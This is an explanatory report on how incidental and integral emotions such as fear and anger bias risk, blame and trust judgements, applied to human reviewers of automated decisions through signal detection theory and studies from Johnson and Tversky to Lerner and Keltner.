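# How fear, anger and other emotions bias judgement, and what this means for human review of automated decisions

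## Emotion, bias and the reviewer's task: the basic ideas

People who are afraid or angry estimate risks, assign blame and weigh advice differently from people who are calm, often even when the feeling has nothing to do with the question they are judging. Psychologists have studied these effects since about 1970. The effects now matter for automated decisions too, because many systems, such as software that reads medical scans or flags benefit claims for fraud, depend on a person to catch their mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers such oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This standard is hard to meet because the overseer can also add errors, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

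Suppose a senior radiologist nearly collides with a lorry on the way to work. Twenty minutes later, her heart still beating fast, she opens her first case of the day, a head scan of a patient she has never met. Software has already analysed the scan and put the probability of a fresh bleed at 4 per cent. She can accept that result or override it, replacing it with her own. Gaube and colleagues use a similar hospital setting to illustrate their account of oversight. A reviewer is someone in her position, who checks an automated output and can accept it or object to it. Does the fright change what she does with the scan?

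### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the general word for feelings, including both brief emotions and longer moods. On most accounts, its defining feature is valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Feelings also differ in arousal, which is how activated a person is, both physically and by their own report. The entry on emotions and moods in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (MIT Press) plots states on these two dimensions. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, while distress is unpleasant but as high in arousal as excitement. Fear and anger are close together on this plot, yet they can have opposite effects on judgement. Much of this difference is explained by their appraisals, which are the evaluations that belong to an emotion, such as how certain or controllable events seem.

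An emotion is a fairly brief reaction to something specific. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research, describe it as a coordinated response that includes bodily changes, facial expression, a subjective feeling and a tendency towards some action, such as withdrawal. A mood is more diffuse and need not have an identifiable trigger. Researchers have not agreed on how to separate the two, and one of the American Psychological Association's two definitions of mood is simply a short-lived emotional state. The distinction matters little for the radiologist, whose fright may have faded into a jittery mood by the time she opens the scan. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, suspect that such a leftover mood is more likely than the original emotion to influence an unrelated judgement, because people usually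 know what caused a strong emotion but lose track of the cause as the emotion fades.

Experimenters mostly measure emotions by asking people to report them, for instance by rating how upset they are from 1 to 5. Facial expressions and skin responses provide other evidence, but they often don't match the ratings. A group that researchers call fearful is therefore usually one whose members rated themselves as more afraid.

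The source of a feeling matters more here than its duration. An integral emotion arises from the decision at hand, like the radiologist's fear that this patient will die if she misses a bleed. An incidental emotion comes from something else but is still present during the decision, like her fright from the lorry. Carryover is the influence of an incidental emotion on an unrelated judgement. According to Lerner and colleagues, people are typically unaware of it.

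In ordinary life, people often feel both kinds of emotion at once. Västfjäll and colleagues imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old girl. The feeling about the girl is integral to the decision to donate and the good mood from the weather is incidental, but the person experiences them as one overall feeling. People cannot reliably tell where a feeling comes from, so they tend to treat whatever they feel as a reaction to whatever they are looking at.

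### When an influence is a bias

A bias is a systematic departure from sound judgement rather than a one-off mistake. A radiologist has a bias if she reads scans as more alarming whenever she has had a fright. Calling something a bias requires a standard of sound judgement, and for carryover the standard is unusually simple. The lorry has no bearing on the patient's brain, so it should not affect how she reads the scan. If she overrides the software's result this morning but would have accepted it for the same scan on a quiet one, at least one of those verdicts rests on something irrelevant, whichever is correct. Experimenters can therefore detect carryover without knowing the right answer. They randomly assign people to watch a frightening film or a neutral one, give everyone the same case and compare the average judgements.

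Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. Lerner and colleagues cite a finding that a country's stock market returns fell when its football team was eliminated from the World Cup. A lost match has little to do with what most listed companies are worth, so a change of mood is a natural explanation, but the finding concerns market prices, not measured feelings.

Carryover can also improve a judgement by luck. A radiologist who habitually approves outputs with little checking might look harder after a fright from a lorry and catch a bleed. The fright would still be biasing her, because it would affect her just as strongly on a day when she was already checking carefully enough.

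Integral emotions are harder to judge. Lerner and colleagues regard them as a defensible input to a decision. This view is understandable, since emotions are typically responses to things that concern a person, including dangers, as Tappolet (2025) notes in *Foundations of Emotion*. The best-known evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to combine emotion with thought. In experiments, these patients repeatedly chose a riskier financial option over a safer one, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that it was a poor choice. Their skin responses suggested that they lacked the bodily signal that gives other people a reasonable fear of high risks.

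But an integral emotion can mislead too. Someone who is afraid to fly may drive instead, although driving the same distance carries a much higher risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the cognitive rationality of an emotion (roughly, whether it fits the facts) from its strategic rationality (whether it serves the person's ends). A radiologist's fear of missing a bleed fits the facts if the scan has a faint bright patch like ones that have turned out to be blood before. It fits them badly if it comes from remembering a patient who died but whose scan looked nothing like this one. An observer might not be able to tell these fears apart. So if reviewers who feared the outcome objected more often, one would need to know how many of the extra objections were right before calling the reviewers biased.

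### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI. In their framework, the reviewer has to detect errors, which can be inaccurate or unfair outputs. Unfair outputs can be counted only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

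A reviewer can accept an output or object to it, and the output is either wrong or sound, so there are four possible outcomes. Objecting to a wrong output is a correct objection, or hit, and accepting it is a miss. Objecting to a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer objects to.

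A reviewer views each output with some degree of suspicion. She is more suspicious of wrong outputs on average, but some sound outputs look worse to her than some wrong ones. Her suspicion can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and one, further up the scale, for wrong outputs. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, d′. It measures how well she tells wrong outputs from sound ones, and at d′ = 0 she can only guess. She objects when her suspicion exceeds a certain level. That level, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is her criterion, c. With a higher c, she must be more suspicious before she objects, so she objects less often.

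Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas for working out d′ and c from the two observed rates. Solving these for the rates gives:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ (phi) turns a distance into a proportion. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Φ(x) is the share of the area to the left of x. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−1.64) is about 0.05, and Φ(x) approaches 1 for large positive x. The peak for wrong outputs lies d′/2 above the midpoint and therefore d′/2 − c above the reviewer's line, so the share of that curve on the side where the reviewer objects is Φ(d′/2 − c). The peak for sound outputs lies d′/2 below the midpoint, so d′/2 has a minus sign in their formula.

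In a hypothetical example, a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 and c = 0 checks 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong. Her hit rate is Φ(0.75), about 0.773, and her false-alarm rate is Φ(−0.75), about 0.227.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 39 (hits) | 11 (misses) | 50 |
| Output sound | 215 (false alarms) | 735 (correct acceptances) | 950 |

She catches more than three quarters of the errors, but only about 15 per cent of her 254 objections are justified, because sound outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one. If every objection reversed a yes-or-no output, 226 decisions would end up wrong, where 50 were wrong before. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the general rule that the best criterion depends on how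 common each kind of case is and on the value of each outcome. In this example, c = 0 is best if a missed error is nineteen times as bad as a needless objection. If the two are equally bad, she should be much more reluctant to object. A criterion is therefore biased when it departs from what the frequencies and the values of the outcomes justify, not merely because it is high or low.

The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for these measures. The reviewer in the example is right 774 times out of 1,000, while a colleague who accepts everything unread is right 950 times. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a similar example, in which two imaginary people try to recognise faces they have seen before. They score 84 and 74 per cent, but both have a d′ of 2, and the lower scorer is just more willing to call a face familiar. Wixted also warns against testing people on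 only one kind of item. An experiment that presents only machine errors cannot distinguish a perceptive reviewer from one who objects to everything.

Confusing sensitivity with the criterion has had practical consequences. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was unexplained until researchers found that differing criteria were partly responsible. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of criterion. Remedies aimed at such a change would fail if the problem were sensitivity.

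d′ is independent of the criterion only if the two curves are normal and equally wide, and researchers can't check this from a task in which reviewers only accept or object. Rare errors also make the measures harder to calculate. A reviewer who sees only five wrong outputs may well catch all of them or none, and a rate of exactly 1 or 0 corresponds to an infinite distance on the bell curve, so researchers have to apply a correction before they can calculate d′ or the criterion.

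### Where emotion could enter

Emotion could affect a reviewer's sensitivity, her criterion, or her willingness to follow the machine. Few experiments have induced an emotion and then counted how many machine errors people caught, so these possible effects are mostly inferred from other tasks.

Sensitivity would fall if the frightened radiologist looked at less of the scan or thought about it less carefully. If her d′ dropped from 1.5 to 1.0 in the example above and c stayed at 0, she would catch 35 errors instead of 39 and wrongly object to 293 sound outputs instead of 215. Fear might equally make her more thorough, and then both figures would improve.

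Alternatively, she might read the scan as well as ever but need more or less suspicion before she objects. Misses and false alarms would then move in opposite directions. Locke and Robinson found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment in which people distinguished a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high one. Participants with marked anxiety or low mood had almost the same sensitivity as the control group (d′ of 3.5 against 3.6), but they leaned less towards the better-paid answer (criterion of 0.05 against −0.13). The most profitable criterion was about −0.4. These participants had lasting symptoms and were judging tones, so the result applies to a briefly frightened reviewer only by analogy.

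The criterion can also shift while overall accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those without AI, although neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller did not manipulate emotion, and a hit in their task meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error. But if emotion affected reviewers in the same way, the effect would not show up in a study that recorded only accuracy.

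A reviewer's willingness to follow the machine is more about her attitude to it than her reading of the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this willingness, too, as a matter of signal detection. Among cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's, accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm.

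Willingness overlaps with the other two quantities. A reviewer who trusts the machine in every case will appear to have a high criterion, and one who trusts it so much that she stops looking will also lose sensitivity. Willingness is still worth treating separately, because a reviewer can notice that an output looks wrong and defer to it anyway. Researchers often measure willingness by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of one half. The radiologist saw the software's 4 per cent before she had studied the scan and never made a first estimate of her own, so results from such experiments do not transfer directly to her.

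## Feelings used as information about risk

The fright from the lorry could change how the radiologist judges the scan without changing what she sees in it. She might feel uneasy while looking at the image and take the unease as a sign that the software's 4 per cent is too low. According to several psychological theories, people use feelings in roughly this way, either in place of the evidence or alongside it. The theories differ over where the feeling comes from and whether careful thought reduces its influence.

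### Four accounts

The feelings-as-information account comes from the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. In *Mood as Information* (2003), they explain that people who evaluate something implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it, and the answer includes any mood they were already in. People can do this without consciously concluding that what they are evaluating caused the feeling. They treat whatever comes to mind during a judgement as relevant unless something makes them doubt that it is.

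The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky something is by how they feel about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people's mental images of something, such as nuclear power, carry positive and negative tags. Someone judging its risk can consult these tags, which takes less effort than recalling accident rates or weighing pros and cons. The feelings are mostly integral, meaning they are about the thing being judged, whereas Schwarz and Clore's best-known experiments concern incidental moods.

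George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed the risk-as-feelings account in 2001, which is mainly about conflict between what people believe and what they feel. A person can judge a risk to be tiny and still be terrified of it, and they often act on the terror. One reason is that feelings depend much more on the outcome a person pictures than on its probability. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) gives Loewenstein's example of a lottery jackpot, which probably feels much the same to imagine whether the odds are 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. It also cites experiments in which the appeal of an emotionally powerful gamble changed relatively little between a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance. If the same holds for the radiologist, picturing a patient who dies of a missed bleed could feel about as bad whether the software puts the probability at 0.4 per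 cent or 4 per cent.

According to Joseph Forgas's 1995 affect infusion model, how much a mood influences a judgement depends on how the person reaches it. Mood has little influence when someone recalls an opinion they already hold or argues towards a conclusion they already want. It has more influence when they use a quick shortcut, in the way Schwarz and Clore describe. Mood also affects long thought about an unusual case, because it makes matching memories and associations easier to recall, and the person uses these to form the judgement.

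The affect heuristic and the affect infusion model therefore have different implications for a reviewer with a puzzling case. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues expect people to rely less on affect the more they deliberate. If so, giving the radiologist another ten minutes should help. If Forgas is right, the extra time could also increase the influence of her mood on her judgement.

### Moods from the news and the weather

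The classic evidence that an unrelated feeling can change how people judge risk comes from a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky. Participants read a short newspaper report of a tragic event, such as one person's death, and then estimated how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur. The sad stories raised estimates across the whole list, whether or not the risks resembled the one in the story. Johnson and Tversky had expected a larger effect on similar risks, so that a death from leukaemia would raise estimates for other cancers more than for accidents. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

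Memory alone doesn't easily explain that pattern. A report of one leukaemia death gives a reader an example of leukaemia, but no examples of fatal accidents. A general bad feeling would affect estimates of both. The experiment resembles the radiologist's situation in that her fright, too, has nothing to do with her patient. But the participants were guessing national frequencies with no evidence in front of them, while the radiologist has a scan, which should leave less room for mood to affect her judgement.

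Schwarz and Clore published two experiments the same year in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 61 students described a happy or sad event in detail and then rated their satisfaction with life. Students who had described a sad event were less satisfied, unless the experimenters had led them to blame the small, soundproofed room for their mood. The students who blamed the room had also just recalled a sad event, so if sadness lowered the ratings only by bringing bad memories to mind, blaming the room should have made little difference.

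The other experiment became much more famous. An interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned 84 people from a university student directory, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a new spell of rain. When the interviewer did not mention the weather, average life satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015). When the interviewer first asked about the weather, the difference disappeared. The experiment combined two kinds of weather with three versions of the call, so each average comes from about 14 people if the groups were equal in size.

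Much larger datasets show no such effect. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey and found an effect of practically zero. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found none in a US sample of about a million people, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the original gap of 1.7 points is implausible because it is larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

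Differences in design may not explain the failures. Schwarz and Clore chose days on which the weather ought to matter most, while the surveys covered the whole year, but the 1983 result came from the rainy days, which followed several similar days, as most rainy days do. Schwarz's better objection is that the 1983 study was about mistaking the source of a mood, and the surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could still be right. Other studies suggest that weather hardly changes people's mood, in which case it could not tell us much about the effects of mood. The weather experiment is best not counted as evidence for or against the theory.

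Mood can also push a judgement the opposite way. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives as better but their housing as worse, presumably because they compared it with the room. A reviewer who has just seen a horrifying case might find the next one mild by comparison.

The effect of a feeling also depends on the question a person is answering. Leonard Martin and colleagues found that people in a happy mood were likely to judge that a sad story had failed to make them sad. Schwarz and Clore reply that the good feeling still meant "I like this", which counts against a story that is supposed to be sad. This makes overrides harder to predict. The radiologist's unease is a reason to object if the software puts the probability of a bleed at 4 per cent, but at 96 per cent it would be a reason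 to agree, and she might accept a false alarm more readily.

### Judging risk from benefit

The affect heuristic was first proposed to explain why people tend to judge more beneficial things as less risky. In reality, risk and benefit tend to rise together if they are related at all, because societies rarely tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as risky and not very beneficial. According to the affect heuristic, they base both ratings on one overall feeling.

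Finucane and colleagues first tested this with time pressure, which should make people rely more on a shortcut. They had 54 students rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Some had as long as they liked and others had 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, which was on the edge of statistical significance. The difference was clearer when they calculated the correlation across students for each item. For alcohol, hurried students who saw more benefit also tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.71), while the unhurried students' ratings were almost unrelated (0.07).

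Their second experiment is a better test of cause and effect. Students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. One group read that nuclear power has a good safety record, that federal regulators work at every plant and that the accident at Three Mile Island harmed nobody's health. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph had not mentioned any benefits.

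The results varied a lot around the averages. The paragraphs changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the attempts. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, did not change 31 per cent of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23 per cent of the time. For two of the twelve combinations of paragraph and technology, the average result went against the prediction, and in both the paragraph described low benefits.

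In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with the same paragraphs and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and found the main effect again. The table shows the average change, on the same ten-point scale, in the rating that each paragraph did not address.

| What people read | Rating not addressed | Predicted change | Average change |
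|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The prediction in the last row failed. People who read that a technology had low benefits rated its benefits considerably lower, but they did not rate it as riskier. Efendić and colleagues suggest that a dull fact about low benefits may not stir much feeling. People who read about nuclear power, for instance, learned that it supplied only a small share of the country's electricity. Or people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous, and this knowledge may cancel out the effect of the feeling.

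A larger problem with both the original experiment and the replication is that neither showed that a change in feeling caused the change in the second rating. People might judge how good a technology is overall and give that rating whichever question they are asked. They might also take "risky" to mean little more than "bad". Or feelings could result from judgements of risk. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, which deals with climate change, notes that much of the research assumes that feelings come first. The experiments do show that information about one attribute affects how people judge another, and the affect heuristic is one plausible explanation.

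Professionals show similar effects. Slovic and colleagues report a study of experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who had to decide whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients were estimated to commit an act of violence, and 41 per cent of them refused to discharge him. Others read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of committing an act of violence, and only 21 per cent refused. In follow-up studies, the "20 out of every 100" wording called up frightening images of someone violent, while the percentage brought to mind one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody. The risk estimates came from another expert, but many automated systems produce the same kind of figure, and their designers have to choose how to word it.

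### Feelings or remembered cases

Memory is the alternative explanation to affect that researchers have tested most directly. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Affect and availability are hard to separate in practice. A radiologist who once missed a fatal bleed may overestimate the risk in later scans because she dreads missing another, or because that patient is the first one she thinks of.

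In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) compared the two explanations in two studies with students, one on 24 types of cancer and one on a mixed set of causes of death. They measured how many cases of each cause the students could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and how much dread each cause evoked. The number of recalled cases predicted the students' judgements best overall, and was also a better guide to real death rates than dread was. Dread mattered more when the students decided how much public money to spend on saving one person, or which cause posed the greater risk of dying, than when they judged how many people die.

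This study tested what predicted people's judgements, so it could not show what caused them. *How do People Judge Risk* (Efendić, 2021) manipulated both factors by asking 143 Americans to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died from a given cause, sometimes with an upsetting picture, such as one of a car crash. Those asked to think of eight gave higher estimates of annual deaths (a median of 30,000, against 25,000 for those asked to think of two). The pictures had no significant effect.

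This does not show that feelings matter less. The pictures barely changed how people felt, moving their average rating from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the study had little chance of detecting an influence of affect. The memory manipulation was odd as well. In more than 60 per cent of judgements people could not think of a single death, and being asked for eight may simply have suggested to them that the cause was common. Efendić also found weak statistical evidence that the two work in sequence, with recalled deaths making people feel worse and the worse feeling raising their estimates.

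If a vivid memory distorts a reviewer's judgement, calming her down will not help much, but showing her how often such cases occur might. Pachur's students had an advantage over a reviewer such as a radiologist because the people they knew were a rough sample of the population, while her most memorable cases are more likely to be her worst ones.

### When a feeling is evidence

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in 1994 that good decisions depend on feelings, which this report has so far treated mainly as a source of error. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people learn over a lifetime to associate imagined outcomes with feelings and the bodily states behind them. A bad feeling about an imagined outcome warns people off it and a good one encourages them to pursue it, so they can reject a poor option without analysing it in full. Slovic and colleagues similarly doubt that anyone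 can use analysis rationally without some guidance from feelings.

The best-known test is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card wins 100 dollars of play money, but occasional penalties total 1,250 dollars for every ten cards, a net loss of 250 dollars. In the other two, every card wins only 50 dollars, but the penalties total 250 dollars for every ten cards, a net gain of 250 dollars. Healthy players gradually switch to the 50-dollar decks. The patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage described earlier played this game and kept choosing the riskier 100-dollar decks.

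In 1997 Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to draw from one, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. The patients did not sweat in advance.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed part of this in 2004. They questioned healthy players in more detail as the game went on, and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. If players know this consciously, an unconscious bodily signal isn't needed to explain their success. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis had never required the signal to be unconscious. They mainly argued that knowledge is not enough, since some patients knew which decks were better and still chose badly.

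This is a fair reply, but there may be another explanation for the patients' behaviour. The bad decks pay well at first and the penalties come later, so a player has to give up an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with similar damage chose about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble changing their minds rather than lack a feeling that warns them of risk. This means the card task gives modest support to the idea that people need feelings to choose well. It is easier to accept the weaker idea that a feeling can reflect something a person has learned.

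A feeling is evidence about a case only if it comes from that case. The fright from the lorry does not, and neither does a dread of missing bleeds that is equally strong for every head scan. A feeling that tends to be stronger when the output is wrong could improve the radiologist's ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones (her sensitivity, in signal detection terms). If the feeling is equally strong either way, it can only change how readily she rejects outputs (her criterion).

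The feeling also has to come from experience with feedback. Players in the card task see what they have won or lost after every draw. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it should be trusted only where there are reliable cues and people have had enough opportunity to learn them. A radiologist who has checked hundreds of faint bright patches against later scans has some reason to take her unease about a new one seriously, even if she cannot explain it.

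Many reviewers have no such record to learn from. When a fraud investigator objects to an output, someone may check whether the objection was right. But if the investigator accepts a wrong output, the error may never be discovered, so years of practice could leave investigators confident about cases where they never learned the right answer.

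## Why fear and anger push judgement in opposite directions

Suppose the lorry driver had been looking at a phone. The radiologist might then arrive at work furious rather than frightened. When psychologists separated fear from anger, they mostly found that frightened people judged risks to be higher and angry people judged them to be lower. Both feelings are unpleasant and both would leave her heart beating fast, so this suggests that her judgement depends on more than how bad she feels. Johnson and Tversky's experiment seems to suggest otherwise, since sad stories raised estimates of all kinds of risk, but they compared bad moods only with good ones.

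Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, proposed the appraisal-tendency framework to explain how two emotions with the same valence could have opposite effects.

### How an appraisal carries over

The framework builds on a 1985 study in which Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate the events behind them. They found six dimensions that distinguish emotions, three of which matter most here. Certainty is how predictable and comprehensible events seem. Control is whether people or circumstances seem to cause events. Responsibility is whether the person blames or credits themselves or someone else for what happened.

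The radiologist's emotion depends on how she appraises the near miss. If she is sure what happened and thinks the driver could have prevented it, she becomes angry. If she thinks mainly about how suddenly it came and how little anyone could have done, she becomes afraid. The appraisal is part of the emotion, so it lasts after the lorry has gone. She then tends to appraise new situations in the same way, a predisposition Lerner and Keltner call an appraisal tendency. It affects only judgements that depend on that kind of appraisal.

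Earlier research found that people consider a hazard riskier if it seems uncertain or if they feel unable to control it. Fear should therefore raise estimates of risk, and anger should lower them. The table shows the typical appraisals for four emotions and the framework's prediction for each.

| Emotion | Certainty | Who or what is in control | Who or what is responsible | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
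| Fear | Low | Circumstances | No clear pattern | Sees more risk and avoids gambles |
| Anger | High | People | Other people | Sees less risk, accepts gambles and blames individuals |
| Sadness | Fairly low | Circumstances | Circumstances | Blames circumstances |
| Happiness | High | People | No clear pattern | Sees less risk |

The argument about anger has a weak step. If the radiologist is angry with the driver, she believes that the driver controlled what happened. To feel safe, she has to believe that she herself controls what happens next. Lerner and Keltner give little argument for moving from the first belief to the second.

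They also expect an appraisal tendency to end once the person has dealt with the problem that caused the emotion, even if the feeling remains. In a 1999 experiment by Julie Goldberg, Lerner and Philip Tetlock, people angry about a crime became more punitive in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. By this logic, the radiologist's anger would affect her work less if she had seen the police stop the lorry.

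### The first tests

In their first test, Lerner and Keltner used Johnson and Tversky's questionnaire, which asked 97 students at the University of California to estimate how many Americans die each year from 12 causes, such as strokes and floods. They measured how prone each student was to fear (of snakes and enclosed places, for example) and to anger, rather than trying to induce either emotion. One item on the anger scale was "Other drivers on the road infuriate me". Fear-prone students gave higher estimates and anger-prone students gave lower ones, although the result for anger only just reached statistical significance.

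Students prone to fear also tended to be prone to anger (a correlation of 0.48), so Lerner and Keltner estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. This design can't show what caused what. People who have lived through more danger might be more fearful and might also, reasonably, expect more deaths. Lerner and Keltner reply that other research links risky lives to anger rather than fear.

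*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports four further studies. In the first, 75 students answered a well-known problem in which they chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and would otherwise save nobody. Fear-prone students leaned towards the certain programme and anger-prone students towards the gamble, whether the problem described the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

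In the second study, 601 participants compared their own chances of various events, such as having a heart attack before age 50, with those of their peers. Fear-prone people were more pessimistic, and both anger-prone and happy people were more optimistic. The similarity between anger and happiness is hard to explain by valence, because anger is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant. The framework predicts it because both emotions involve similar appraisals of certainty and control.

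If these appraisals cause the difference, emotion should matter most for ambiguous events, because a feeling of control has less effect on judgement when an event is plainly within or outside a person's control. In the third study, with 118 participants, the difference between fearful and angry people was much smaller for unambiguous events.

In the fourth study, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger and found the same pattern, which is better evidence that the emotion affects the judgement. They also found that appraisals of control statistically accounted for at least part of the emotion's effect, but appraisals of certainty did not. An experiment that changed people's sense of control directly would be a stronger test of whether control explains the effect. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites a gambling experiment by Tamar Kugler and colleagues in which angry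 participants took more risks than fearful ones.

### Americans after 11 September 2001

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September, Lerner and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff tested the framework on strong emotions about a real danger. In November 2001 they randomly assigned members of a nationally representative panel of Americans to a fear, anger or sadness group. Participants answered from home through their televisions, and 973 gave usable answers. The fear group wrote about what frightened them most about the attacks and then saw news chosen to frighten them further, such as a report on bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what made them angriest and then saw news such as a report of people celebrating the attacks.

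Participants judged the probability of five terrorism-related events and three routine risks, such as other violent crime, over the next 12 months (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*). *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear increased risk estimates and plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both. The pattern was the same for emotions people already felt. Men were more optimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 per cent of that gap. All the groups greatly overestimated the danger, so the angry participants' lower estimates happened to be closer to the truth.

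Carpenter (2003), in *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, notes that fear made people more pessimistic about terrorism and also about being hurt or killed by unrelated causes. The information in a frightening news report on bioterrorism could raise even a calm person's estimate of the risk of terrorism, but it does not easily explain the pessimism about unrelated causes.

The study had no neutral group because Small, Lerner and Fischhoff considered it impossible to evoke neutral feelings about the attacks, as they explain in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (2006). The experiment therefore shows that fear and anger had different effects, but not how far each moved people from the estimates they would have made in a calmer state. The groups' emotions were also fairly similar. On a scale from 0 to 8, the anger group rated its anger at 5.40, while the sadness group rated its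 anger at 4.82, higher than its own sadness (4.65).

### Blame

Anger affects other judgements besides risk. Keltner, Ellsworth and Kari Edwards compared it with sadness in two experiments in *Beyond simple pessimism* (1993). In the first, sad participants thought events caused by circumstances were more likely than angry participants did, and angry participants thought events caused by people were more likely than sad participants did. In the second, when judging an ambiguous event, sad participants held circumstances more responsible and angry participants held individuals more responsible. The emotions were incidental, and the events were everyday ones such as missing a cab.

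Small and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the national sample by counting the causes that people mentioned when they wrote about their feelings.

| Share of people who mentioned | Anger group (312 people) | Sadness group (334 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 73% | 33% |
| A person or group of people | 58% | 29% |
| Circumstances | 31% | 11% |

The anger group mentioned people more often than the sadness group did, as in 1993, but it also mentioned circumstances more often. The two groups' answers were about equally long, so this was not because angry people wrote more. In the fear group, 37 per cent mentioned a cause, which suggests that anger led people to give more causes, rather than sadness leading them to give fewer.

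According to Small and colleagues, the results may differ from those of 1993 because the emotions in the national study were integral, meaning that people were explaining the event that had upset them. A simpler reason may be that the researchers counted causes in the answers to the questions meant to evoke the emotion. Someone who explains why the attacks make them angry is likely to mention the attackers, while someone who explains why the attacks make them sad is likely to mention the victims. The 1993 experiments are therefore better evidence of how anger carries over to unrelated events.

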